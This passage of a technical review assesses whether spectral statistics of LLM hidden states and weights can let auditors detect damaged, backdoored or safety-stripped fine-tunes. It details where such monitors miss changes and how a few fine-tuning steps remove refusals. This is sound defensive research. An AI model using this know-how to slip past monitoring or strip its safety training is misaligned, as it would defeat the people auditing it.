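The cause is that a handful of entries in a language model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe them in detail. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 when the median was 0.2. These entries always occupy the same two coordinates and appear on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69%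 to 37%, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They act as constants that the network depends on, whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the affected hidden state keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that such a token must concentrate the spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared length of the massive token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Along the direction of the massive token, the matrix $Z$ has a squared length of at least $M$, plus whatever the other tokens contribute in that direction. The largest singular value is at least as large as the stretch along any one direction, so

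$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the massive one. If the first token is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, the top direction holds at least 99.9% of the total even when $\alpha$ is zero. The same team then removed the component that creates the massive activation in LLaMA3-8B, and the spectral entropy in the middle layers stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

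Subtracting the average row does not solve the problem, because massive tokens are rare and remain far from the average. Wang's texts have about 121 tokens each. If one token per text is massive, then $p = 1/121$, and by the formula for rare triggered inputs, the massive tokens add variance of $p(1-p)$ times their squared distance from the rest. For that to make up 99.5% of the total variance, the distance would have to be about 156 times the typical spread of the other tokens, which is ordinary for massive activations.

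Published figures for the same model can disagree depending on whether the analysis includes the start token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and finds that explaining the variance of the model's hidden states takes hundreds of directions, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a near-total collapse in the middle layers. This is probably because only one of the two analyses included the start token. Comparisons between checkpoints need to treat that token the same way in both.

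Wang divides each token's hidden state by its root-mean-square value so that no token dominates through vector length alone. At layer 14, this raised the covariance effective rank from 1.06 to 309. At the last layer, the rank barely changed (192.9 to 192.2) because the model's final normalisation had already evened out the lengths. RankMe was less sensitive to these differences in length and gave 120 on the raw states at layer 14.

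Centring can reverse the direction of a result. In a second set of runs with the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell for all three seeds, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. The original uncentred RankMe, computed on the same hidden states, rose by 14.4 and 10.5 for two seeds and fell by 1.5 for the third. A plausible reason is that the high learning rate shrinks the average vector's share of the uncentred total, which is about 39% in a healthy model. The smaller share makes the uncentred spectrum more even, although the spread around the average narrows. Papers rarely state whether the matrix was centred, so readers often cannot tell which result to expect.

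### Alarms compared with the held-out loss

To find out when the statistics move, which final values can't show, Wang trained one healthy model per seed for 300 steps and then branched each checkpoint into four continuations of 600 steps. One stayed healthy, one used duplicated data and one used the high learning rate. The fourth trained on grade-school mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate. It resembles a real update that succeeds at its own goal, since its loss on unseen mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on Dolly texts rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Because the branches share a history, Wang knew exactly when training went wrong.

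Every 10 steps Wang measured five statistics: centred RankMe, covariance effective rank, the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance, mean cosine similarity, and a measure of how far the spectrum is from flat. Each one went into a CUSUM test, a standard method that detects a change by adding up small deviations. If $z_t$ is the statistic's distance above its healthy baseline in standard deviations, the running sum is

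$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and the test raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. A statistic that stays 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline adds 1 to the sum at every measurement, and one that returns to the baseline lets the sum drain back to zero. A second sum, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, watches for falls. Five statistics in two directions make ten tests, and the first alarm from any of them counts.

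Wang took the baselines and thresholds only from the healthy branches of two seeds, tested on the third, and rotated the seeds so that each served as the test seed. A simpler competing alarm went off when the held-out loss rose more than three standard deviations above its healthy mean, which also came from the other two seeds.

| Branch | First alarm from the statistics (steps) | Loss alarm (steps) | Lead of the statistics, by seed |
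|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Duplicated data | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Mathematics problems | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460, 450 | none | |

The statistics detected every damaged branch within 60 steps, but in only one case of nine did they detect it before the loss did, and then by a single measurement. The loss detects damage early here because averaging over 31,000 tokens leaves almost no noise in it, so even slight damage pushes it over the threshold at once. Whether the statistics give early warning therefore depends on how strict the loss threshold is. On the mathematics branches, the loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.30 above the healthy branch, which was Wang's criterion for serious damage, and the statistics raised an alarm more than 100 steps before that. But the loss had already crossed the strict threshold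 at step 10.

The direction of the alarm gave some indication of the kind of failure. Duplicated data triggered only the upward alarm on centred RankMe, while the high learning rate triggered the downward alarm first. The pattern was less clear in the mathematics branches, where centred RankMe triggered the downward alarm early for two of the three seeds and the upward alarm later for all three. It ended slightly above its starting value, so an auditor who saw only the final checkpoint would miss the initial fall.

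The false alarms are a more serious problem than the missing lead. In all three rotations the test raised an alarm on the healthy branch, once after only 60 steps. Healthy models trained with different seeds settle at slightly different values, and CUSUM adds up that constant gap. In one rotation the held-out seed had a centred RankMe of 814.2, while the two calibration seeds were near 813 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gap of about 2.4 standard deviations adds 1.9 to the sum at every measurement, so the sum approaches the lowest threshold, about 12, in six measurements.

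Subtracting each branch's own value at the fork removes this gap. Wang tried this afterwards, and the healthy branch of that seed no longer raised an alarm, though the other two still did, at steps 140 and 240. With this change, the statistics never gave an earlier warning than the loss. This is a reason to compare a suspect model with its own parent checkpoint where possible, instead of with a population of healthy models.

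Two calibration seeds are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. To keep the combined rate below 5%, each of the ten tests must stay below 0.5%, but with two healthy runs the only observable rates are 0%, 50% and 100%. Wang simulated twelve channels of independent noise and set the thresholds so that two calibration series raised no alarm. On new series, at least one channel raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

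An outside auditor would face larger sources of variation than random seeds. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect the effective rank of the matrix that turns hidden states into vocabulary scores. Some models with a very low effective rank performed well, and loss on ordinary text predicted performance on new text better than effective rank did. They advise comparing such statistics only between models trained with matched settings, which an auditor of someone else's model often cannot arrange.

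All of Wang's results come from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the finding that the statistics give no earlier warning than the loss may not hold for larger models. The method is still a good template, because it compares the statistics fairly with the loss and tests for false alarms on a healthy run that was not used to set the thresholds.

### Intrinsic dimension, overfitting and grokking

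*Less is More* offers more encouraging evidence, using the mean local intrinsic dimension instead of a spectrum. It found that this mean fell at every layer on the kind of text used for fine-tuning, with the largest drops in the middle and last layers. The study also tracked the mean during training.

When the study trained a BERT model to classify emotions in dialogue, the mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose slowly to about 8. Validation loss rose strongly over those later epochs, a clear sign of overfitting. This agrees with Wang's duplicated-data runs, where memorising a few examples also coincided with an increase in dimensions. However, the study measured both quantities only once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show which began to rise first.

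In a model that tracks what a user wants during a conversation, validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, but accuracy at the task kept improving until about 25,000. The local dimension kept falling until then and levelled off when accuracy did. This is good evidence that a geometric statistic can contain information the loss lacks, although here the levelling off marked the end of useful learning and not the start of damage.

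The study also covers grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The experiments used a tiny transformer trained on addition modulo 197. The local dimension of the training data rose at first, then dropped in the runs that went on to generalise and stayed roughly flat in those that did not. The drop coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, so it gave no advance warning, although *Less is More* describes it as predicting grokking. The statistic is still useful because it needs no held-out examples.

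Other work on grokking does find statistics that change before generalisation, but the timing depends heavily on the statistic chosen. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that the spectral entropy of the hidden states fell below a threshold about 1,020 steps before generalisation in all ten seeds. The same fall occurred in simpler networks that never generalised, where it would have given a false alarm. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, used another measure of concentration, the effective rank of the embedding matrix, in similar tasks and found that it kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the network had generalised.

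A detector with a high AUROC can still give unreliable alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) builds a grokking detector from the probabilities a model gives to correct answers. The detector separated runs that grokked from those that did not with an AUROC of about 0.93. At the chosen threshold, it caught four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also raised alarms on six of the twelve runs that did not grok. With another set of seeds, the same threshold produced almost no alarms. There is also a theoretical limit, since *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) proves that the timing of generalisation cannot in general be worked out from the training dynamics alone.

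### The Collapse Index

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of early warning, for a statistic called the Collapse Index. The method links each hidden state to its nearest neighbours, fills in the resulting triangles and counts the connected pieces, loops and voids. At each epoch it updates this shape around the points that moved most. The index is a weighted sum of six terms, with weights that Kalinowski set by intuition: how easily small edits could destroy the loops (0.4), turnover in the cells that define the shape (0.3), the share of the structure that needs recomputing (0.15), and the drops in the numbers of pieces, loops and voids (0.05 each).

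The language-model tests fine-tuned three small sentence encoders for 30 epochs to rate how similar two sentences are. The learning rate was $10^{-3}$, fifty times the peak rate that *Less is More* used for its BERT model, so the runs may have been unusually prone to collapse. Kalinowski measured how far the index led the model's performance by shifting one against the other in time and finding the lag with the strongest correlation. For the encoder already adapted to sentence similarity, the best lag at layer 6 averaged 5.6 epochs, with a mean correlation of −0.58, so a high index tended to come before poor performance.

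For the standard BERT model, the correlation was positive at all four layers tested, between 0.31 and 0.59, so a high index tended to come before better performance. An alarm tuned on one encoder would have given the wrong signal on the other. The lagged correlation was stronger than the unlagged one in only 52% of the settings for BERT, and in 63% to 66% for the other two.

Even the favourable correlations are weak evidence that the index gives early warning. Two quantities that drift smoothly over 30 epochs will correlate at many different lags, and the best lag can be computed only after the run ends. The index also standardises its components within each run. If it uses the mean and spread of the whole run, its value at epoch 5 depends on later epochs, and a live monitor would have to calculate it differently. The study sets no alarm threshold and reports no false-alarm rate on healthy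 runs. In the language-model tests, the index reacted about 1.4 epochs before a standard measure of anisotropy, but in the knowledge-graph tests it reacted first in only 30% of cases.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify crashes, applies a fixed rule that stops training when the exponent describing the tail of a spectrum falls below 2. For the median BERT run, the rule triggered at epoch 5, two epochs before the validation loss visibly worsened. For ALBERT, a related model that reuses the same weights in every layer, it triggered at epoch 11.2 on average, whereas stopping on validation loss would have ended training at epoch 8.0. An early warning found in one architecture may therefore not carry over, even to a closely related one.

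### When the loss stays normal

In all of these damaged runs, the harm eventually showed in the loss or in task performance. The clean examples in a backdoor's training data keep the loss on ordinary text near normal, so the loss gives little warning of a backdoor. But those examples may also keep the hidden states close to their old values. Wang's largest shifts came from duplicated data, which also worsened the loss the most, and none of these experiments added a hidden behaviour while keeping the loss fixed.

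The closest thing to such a case is Wang's control, which trained on one category of questions. The loss rose by only 2.2%, yet centred RankMe ended 4.2 standard deviations from its healthy value and mean cosine similarity ended 7.5 away. This suggests that the statistics can detect quite slight changes, but the loss also showed this one, moving by roughly 4 standard deviations by the same calculation. The training was also harmless, so an auditor who treated the shift as a sign of tampering would have been wrong. When few of the inspected models have been tampered with, false alarms like this can easily outnumber real detections.

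Wang also had the advantage of reference texts from the same collection as the healthy training data. An auditor looking for a backdoor has no similar basis for choosing texts. CUSUM also needs a series of checkpoints. A developer who fine-tunes on data that someone else may have poisoned has these checkpoints, but a user who downloads only the finished model does not.

Some researchers have tried to predict harmful behaviour that ordinary loss may not reveal, such as emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks drift along chosen directions to predict it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no internal signal that consistently predicted when emergent misalignment would begin.

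Wang's design would suit a direct test on backdoors. A researcher could branch a poisoned run and its harmless control from one healthy checkpoint and check that the loss on clean text stays the same in both. Repeating this with several seeds would show whether any difference between the two runs' statistics exceeds the normal variation between healthy runs.

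## How ordinary post-training moves the same statistics

Post-training changes the hidden states of nearly every released chat model for legitimate reasons. It turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. A shift in a global statistic is therefore suspicious only if these stages would not normally produce it.

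### Rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues followed the covariance effective rank through the pretraining of two families of open models: OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and used the last-token states from the final layer. They also fitted a power law to the spectrum,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

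where a larger $\alpha$ means that variance falls off faster from one direction to the next.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It collapsed at the start, while the learning rate was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned which short word sequences were common in their training data. After that, variance concentrated in the leading directions and the rank fell, while accuracy on factual questions rose sharply. In the larger OLMo-2 model, the rank kept rising and falling late in training. In each of six models, checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to be more accurate on science exam questions, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89.

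To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model trained with the same loss. It went through all three phases only when some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Common tokens separated first. By the time rare tokens separated, no spare dimensions were left, so the model reused the dominant directions for them, which concentrated the variance. Language models normally meet both conditions, so the rank can double between two checkpoints of a healthy pretraining run.

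The same study also tested which directions matter for the models' accuracy. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of the larger OLMo-2 model's hidden states cut its accuracy on the science questions from 97% to 16%. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 97%. The strongest directions weigh most in the covariance effective rank and the participation ratio, yet they contributed almost nothing to this task. Training that alters only the weaker directions could therefore change behaviour a great deal while hardly moving either statistic.

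### Opposite shifts from different stages of post-training

Li and colleagues studied post-training using the checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning raised the effective rank throughout, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it further. In both stages $\alpha$ fell, so the spectrum became flatter. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, steadily lowered the rank and made the spectrum steeper.

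Li and colleagues offer a reason for the rise in rank under DPO. Its loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single negative example, and contrastive training is known to raise the rank in vision networks. Under reinforcement learning, the rank fell and the model's solutions became less varied. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a link between rank and variety is only correlational.

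Supervised fine-tuning also seems to change a model's internal features more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen models many new features and removed many existing ones, whereas reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. A benign fine-tune on example answers may therefore look more drastic to an auditor than a long course of reinforcement learning.

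The direction of the net shift depends on the model and its training recipe. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three released Qwen base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Effective rank in the later half of the network was 12 to 19% lower in the post-trained versions. The researchers also trained two of the base models with reinforcement learning, and the rank fell in every run, as it did in the last stage of Tülu. Their inputs were long synthetic sequences of letters rather than web text, so the figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. But an auditor who had learned from Tülu's first two stages that fine-tuning raises the rank would have flagged ordinary Qwen assistants as abnormal.

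A shift of 12 to 19% is large compared with the shift caused by some damaging training. In one set of Wang's runs where the learning rate was far too high, centred RankMe fell by at most about 2%. The models, layers and texts differ, but a threshold loose enough to pass a normal Qwen assistant would probably have missed that damage.

Li, Zheng and colleagues also prove that a change in the spectrum need not mean any change in function. Suppose a network computes $y = g(x)$ from the hidden state $x$ at some layer. Multiply $x$ by an invertible matrix $G$ and let the rest of the network undo this first:

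$$x \to Gx, \qquad g \to g \circ G^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma \to G \Sigma G^\top.$$

The outputs stay the same for every input, but the new covariance can be any covariance matrix of the same ordinary rank, so the effective rank can take almost any value. The rotations discussed earlier can change behaviour without changing the statistic, whereas stretching can change the statistic without changing behaviour. The study showed this in small trained networks by shrinking one component of the hidden states tenfold and compensating at the output. The effective rank changed by a factor of 0.9 to 1.7, while the measured behaviour stayed the same. In a real transformer, the normalisation layers allow only rotations as exact symmetries, so ordinary training cannot stretch the hidden states this freely.

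Li, Zheng and colleagues rewarded small networks for using only part of what they had learned in pretraining. In 172 runs, the unrewarded information shrank to less than a tenth of its former share of the variance, but in 153 of these a linear probe could still recover it at least 90% as well as before. A fall in effective rank after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information.

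### Reshaping, rotation and routing

Weights can be compared without reference texts. Qi and colleagues provide the broadest data on how post-training changes weights. They analysed 12 training chains from eight model families, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each chain starts from a pretrained model and continues through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

Their method begins with the singular value decomposition of a pretrained weight matrix, $W_0 = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ now holds the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the weights. Each one belongs to a route through the layer. The component of the input along $v_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i$, becomes the component of the output along $u_i$. Writing the weight change in these coordinates as $P = U^\top \Delta W V$ splits it into three parts:

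$$\Delta W = \underbrace{U\,\mathrm{diag}(P)\,V^\top}_{\text{reshaping}} + \underbrace{U\,(P - \mathrm{diag}(P))\,V^\top}_{\text{rotation}} + \underbrace{\Delta W - U P V^\top}_{\text{routing}}.$$

Reshaping strengthens or weakens existing routes. Rotation connects an input direction to the output direction of a different route. Routing, which exists only when the matrix is not square, connects the layer to directions that the pretrained matrix did not use.

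For small updates, the singular values respond almost entirely to the reshaping part, because the first-order change in $\sigma_i$ is the diagonal entry $P_{ii}$. For example, in a 2 by 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.3 to the first diagonal entry raises the larger singular value from 3 to 3.3. Putting the 0.3 in the top-right entry instead raises it only to 3.017, even though the second input direction now feeds into the first output direction.

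In all but three of the training steps that Qi and colleagues studied, reshaping made up at most 1.1% of the squared size of the update. They conclude that post-training mainly reorganises existing routes. But the share is small partly because reshaping involves so few of the entries in $P$. A matrix with 1,000 singular values has 1,000 diagonal entries in $P$ and 999,000 others, so reshaping would make up only 0.1% of the squared size of even a random update within these coordinates. Any training that does not specifically scale the routes will leave the singular values close to where they were.

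Qi and colleagues listed the singular values of each matrix before and after training and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists. Averaged over a model's matrices, it exceeded 0.9999 for every training step, including those that greatly changed behaviour. The largest update, from supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, was 29% of the size of the original weights and raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 21% to 60%, but the cosine similarity was still 0.99993. Reinforcement learning applied directly to another base model, MiMo-7B, raised the score from 10% to 50% with an update only 0.2% of the size of the weights. In an average matrix of that model, no singular value moved by more than about 0.02% of the largest one.

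Cosine similarity is a lenient test here because any two lists of positive numbers in descending order are somewhat similar. Even a flat spectrum and one that declines linearly to zero have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Qi and colleagues therefore also report the largest movement of any single value relative to the top one. It reached 8.6% in the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B but stayed below 0.04% in all the reinforcement and preference training that followed supervised fine-tuning. The stable rank of the weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, changed by about 3% at most. The spectrum of the full weights can therefore change measurably under heavy training, but it barely changes under lighter training.

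The study also removed the reshaping part from finished models to test whether their performance depended on it. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the score, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its full performance. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell from 49% to 29%, and it got stuck in loops of reconsidering, using the word "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. In most of the other cases, the reshaping part was so small that removing a random piece of the same size made no clear difference either, so those cases provide little evidence about whether the reshaping part matters.

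### A ruined model with a normal spectrum

Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training barely changes the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random noise to each weight matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled to the size of the real post-training update. The table compares the results on grade-school mathematics problems and on plain Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

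| Model | Average change in effective rank of the weights | Mathematics accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 59.5% | 18.1 |
| Base model plus random noise | 0.50% | 4–5% | 33.1 |
| Base model plus real update | 0.13% | 64.5% | 50.1 |

Both the noise, which ruined the model, and the real update, which produced a working assistant, moved the effective rank by half a percent or less. The same held for all seven pairs of base and chat models that Altaf tested. The real updates moved the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than noise of equal size, so the weights contain some evidence of structure, but it is visible only when the updates are compared with noise.

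The perplexity column weakens the case for monitoring held-out loss, which gave the earliest alarms in Wang's experiments. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rose from 2.90 to 3.50 in the ruined model and to 3.91 in the working assistant. Chat training makes a model worse at predicting plain encyclopedia text, so an alarm based on this loss would have rated the working assistant as more damaged than the ruined model.

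The spectrum of the full weights is therefore close to useless to an auditor trying to detect any post-training, benign or malicious. Backdoor training that changes the weights by a fraction of a percent would be no easier to find this way than MiMo's reinforcement learning. The spectrum of the weight change contains more information.

### The chat-template confound

Hidden states are still the more promising place to look, but comparing them before and after post-training introduces its own error. A chat model takes its input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and whose turn comes next. Base models have no chat template. The obvious comparison is to run the chat model on templated prompts and the base model on raw text, but then the difference between their hidden states reflects both the training and the formatting.

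Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters in three pairs of base and chat models, using hidden states from the last token of 200 harmful requests. Subtracting the base model's hidden state from the chat model's gives one shift vector per prompt, and these vectors form a matrix. Nakamura defines effective rank as the number of singular directions of the uncentred matrix needed to cover 95% of its total squared length. The table gives the effective rank, averaged over layers, for four versions of the matrix.

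| Matrix | How it is formed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Chat model with template minus base model on raw text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched | Chat model with template minus base model with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within the chat model | Chat model with template minus chat model on raw text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | Template-matched shift for each harmful request minus the average such shift for harmless ones | 41 | 43 | 59 |

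Matching the template removes the formatting effect from the rank. The naive rank was 3.9 times too high for Llama, 2.0 times for Gemma and 2.2 times for Qwen. The matrix within the chat model involves no difference in training, yet it has a higher rank than the template-matched matrix in every pair, so formatting alone can produce a more complicated shift than all of post-training.

The template-matched matrix still does not isolate what post-training did to safety, because post-training shifts the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same direction. The matrix has low rank mostly because of this shared average shift. Subtracting the average raises the rank to between 76 and 80 in all three pairs. Centred statistics ignore a constant shift, so the figures of 12 to 17 directions are little help in predicting what such a statistic would detect.

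The difference-in-differences matrix removes the average shift on harmless questions and keeps what is specific to harmful requests. Nakamura compared its top direction with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues defined in 2024 as the chat model's average hidden state on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The cosine similarity was 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. It was never above 0.39 with the naive and template-matched matrices.

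This recovery is partly built into the method. Write $\bar{c}$ for the chat model's average hidden state and $\bar{b}$ for the base model's. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

$$(\bar{c}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{b}_{\text{harmful}}) - (\bar{c}_{\text{harmless}} - \bar{b}_{\text{harmless}}) = (\bar{c}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{c}_{\text{harmless}}) - (\bar{b}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{b}_{\text{harmless}}).$$

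The first bracketed term on the right is the refusal direction. The match will be poor mainly when the base model already strongly separates the two kinds of prompt, which may be why Qwen's figure is lower.

Low rank is also common. Nakamura built the same kind of matrix for contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English versus French and questions versus statements. The ranks were roughly 31 to 37 in Llama and Gemma, which is 1.9 to 2.7 times the figure for safety but still tiny compared with the several thousand dimensions available. An auditor who finds that a suspect model differs from its parent along only a few dozen directions has therefore learned almost nothing about what the model learned in training.

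Nakamura deleted some directions from the chat models' hidden states to find out which ones affect refusals. Deleting the top three directions of the template-matched matrix cut Gemma's refusal rate from 99% to zero, Qwen's from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Deleting three random directions left the refusal rates between 94% and 99%. Deleting only the second-strongest direction in Llama had no effect on refusals, so the share of the shift that a direction accounts for is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

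The template may also have affected the results on Tülu. Li and colleagues do not state which texts or template they used for its post-training checkpoints, so some of the change between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint could come from formatting. Formatting is less likely to explain the steady trends within each stage, since consecutive checkpoints presumably received the same inputs.

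### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both models need the same template, as well as the same texts and layer. This is easy when the suspect is a fine-tuned chat model, because its parent is usually a chat model too. When the parent is a base model, some distortion remains even with the same template, because the base model never learned what the markers mean. Many templates also end every prompt with the same marker, so a matrix of last-token states describes that marker in different contexts rather than the last words of the texts.

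The auditor should also choose the layer before seeing the results, because the choice can change the reported value substantially. In Nakamura's template-matched comparison of the two Qwen models, the effective rank was 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24.

The reference model must be the suspect model's actual parent. Altaf checked this by computing the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which was at least 0.99 for ordinary post-training. It was 0.00 for one released OLMo-2 model and its supposed base, which did not share the same initial weights. The true parent was a different checkpoint. The difference between the model and the wrong base had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 of the real update, so its spectrum did not reveal the mistake.

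Measuring updates from the wrong parent checkpoint might also explain an odd result in Qi and colleagues' data. Two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained with supervision and the other with reinforcement learning, had nearly identical updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rotation parts. Other pairs of independently trained models reached 0.15 at most. Qi and colleagues attribute the similarity to matched training data. But if neither model started from the checkpoint used as the base, both measured updates would include the same mismatch and look alike. The reinforcement-learning update was also more than ten times as large as in most other chains.

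The auditor needs a benign fine-tune of the same size as a control, because comparison with random noise is not enough. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the updates had a stable rank of 0.097 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for random noise. Training on Wikipedia articles gave 0.093 and training on Python code gave 0.094, so the low value was not specific to alignment training. Altaf also ran DPO twice on the same pairs of answers, once normally and once with the preferred answer swapped in a random half of the pairs. Only the normal run learned the preferences, yet the updates had almost the same stable rank, 0.053 in the normal run and 0.055 in the swapped one.

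The size of an update is the norm of the weight difference divided by the norm of the parent's weights, so the auditor can measure it and match it in the control without knowing what the suspect was trained on. Matching size alone may not be enough. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the update from training on code had a stable rank of 0.034 and the update from Wikipedia had one of 0.020, a gap far larger than the difference between seeds. Where the auditor can guess the kind of data and the number of training steps, the control should match those too.

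For any statistic $s$, the quantity to test is how much further the suspect has moved from the parent than the control has:

$$(s_{\text{suspect}} - s_{\text{parent}}) - (s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{parent}}) = s_{\text{suspect}} - s_{\text{control}}.$$

The parent's value cancels, although the auditor still needs the parent to train the control and match its size. To judge whether the remaining gap is unusual, the auditor needs several controls trained with different seeds and data samples.

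## Fine-tuning that removes safety training

A chat model can lose most of its refusals within a few steps of training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured its attack success rate, the share of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark that it answered harmfully. The rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

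Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. After 25 steps, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55%, so a routine check of its abilities would have exposed the damage.

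Training a LoRA adapter had a milder effect. With 100 examples, the attack success rate stayed low, at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples it reached 44.8%, while the MMLU score fell only to 65% and a reading-comprehension score rose slightly. An extra warning would be most useful here, because the model has lost many of its refusals but its other abilities look almost normal.

### A change in the first few tokens

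Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute this fragility to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to undo this change to the first few tokens. After a few steps, the model's next-token probabilities had shifted much more at the start of a reply than later on.

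An average over all tokens may miss a change this concentrated. Wang's reference texts have about 121 tokens each. Suppose each text were a harmful request with its reply, and fine-tuning shifted the hidden states at only three positions per text. By the formula for rare triggers, with $p = 3/121$, the covariance effective rank in the earlier 100-dimensional example would fall from 100 to 98.3. If only one text in ten contained a harmful request, it would fall to 99.97. This calculation is probably too pessimistic about detection, because all positions share the same weights, so the other hidden states would shift somewhat too. But encyclopedia articles contain no assistant replies, which could make the change harder to detect.

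The last token of each prompt is a better choice of row, because a chat model computes the first token of its reply there. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also notes that averaging hidden states over a prompt can weaken a signal. The prompts should include both harmful and harmless requests, because centring removes any shift common to every row.

### What survives the loss of refusals

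Even if the matrix contains the right rows, its spectrum may change little. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after benign fine-tuning, although the model had become more likely to comply. If the two kinds of prompt form separate groups in a chat model's hidden states, fine-tuning that merged them would remove the variance between them and could change the spectrum noticeably.

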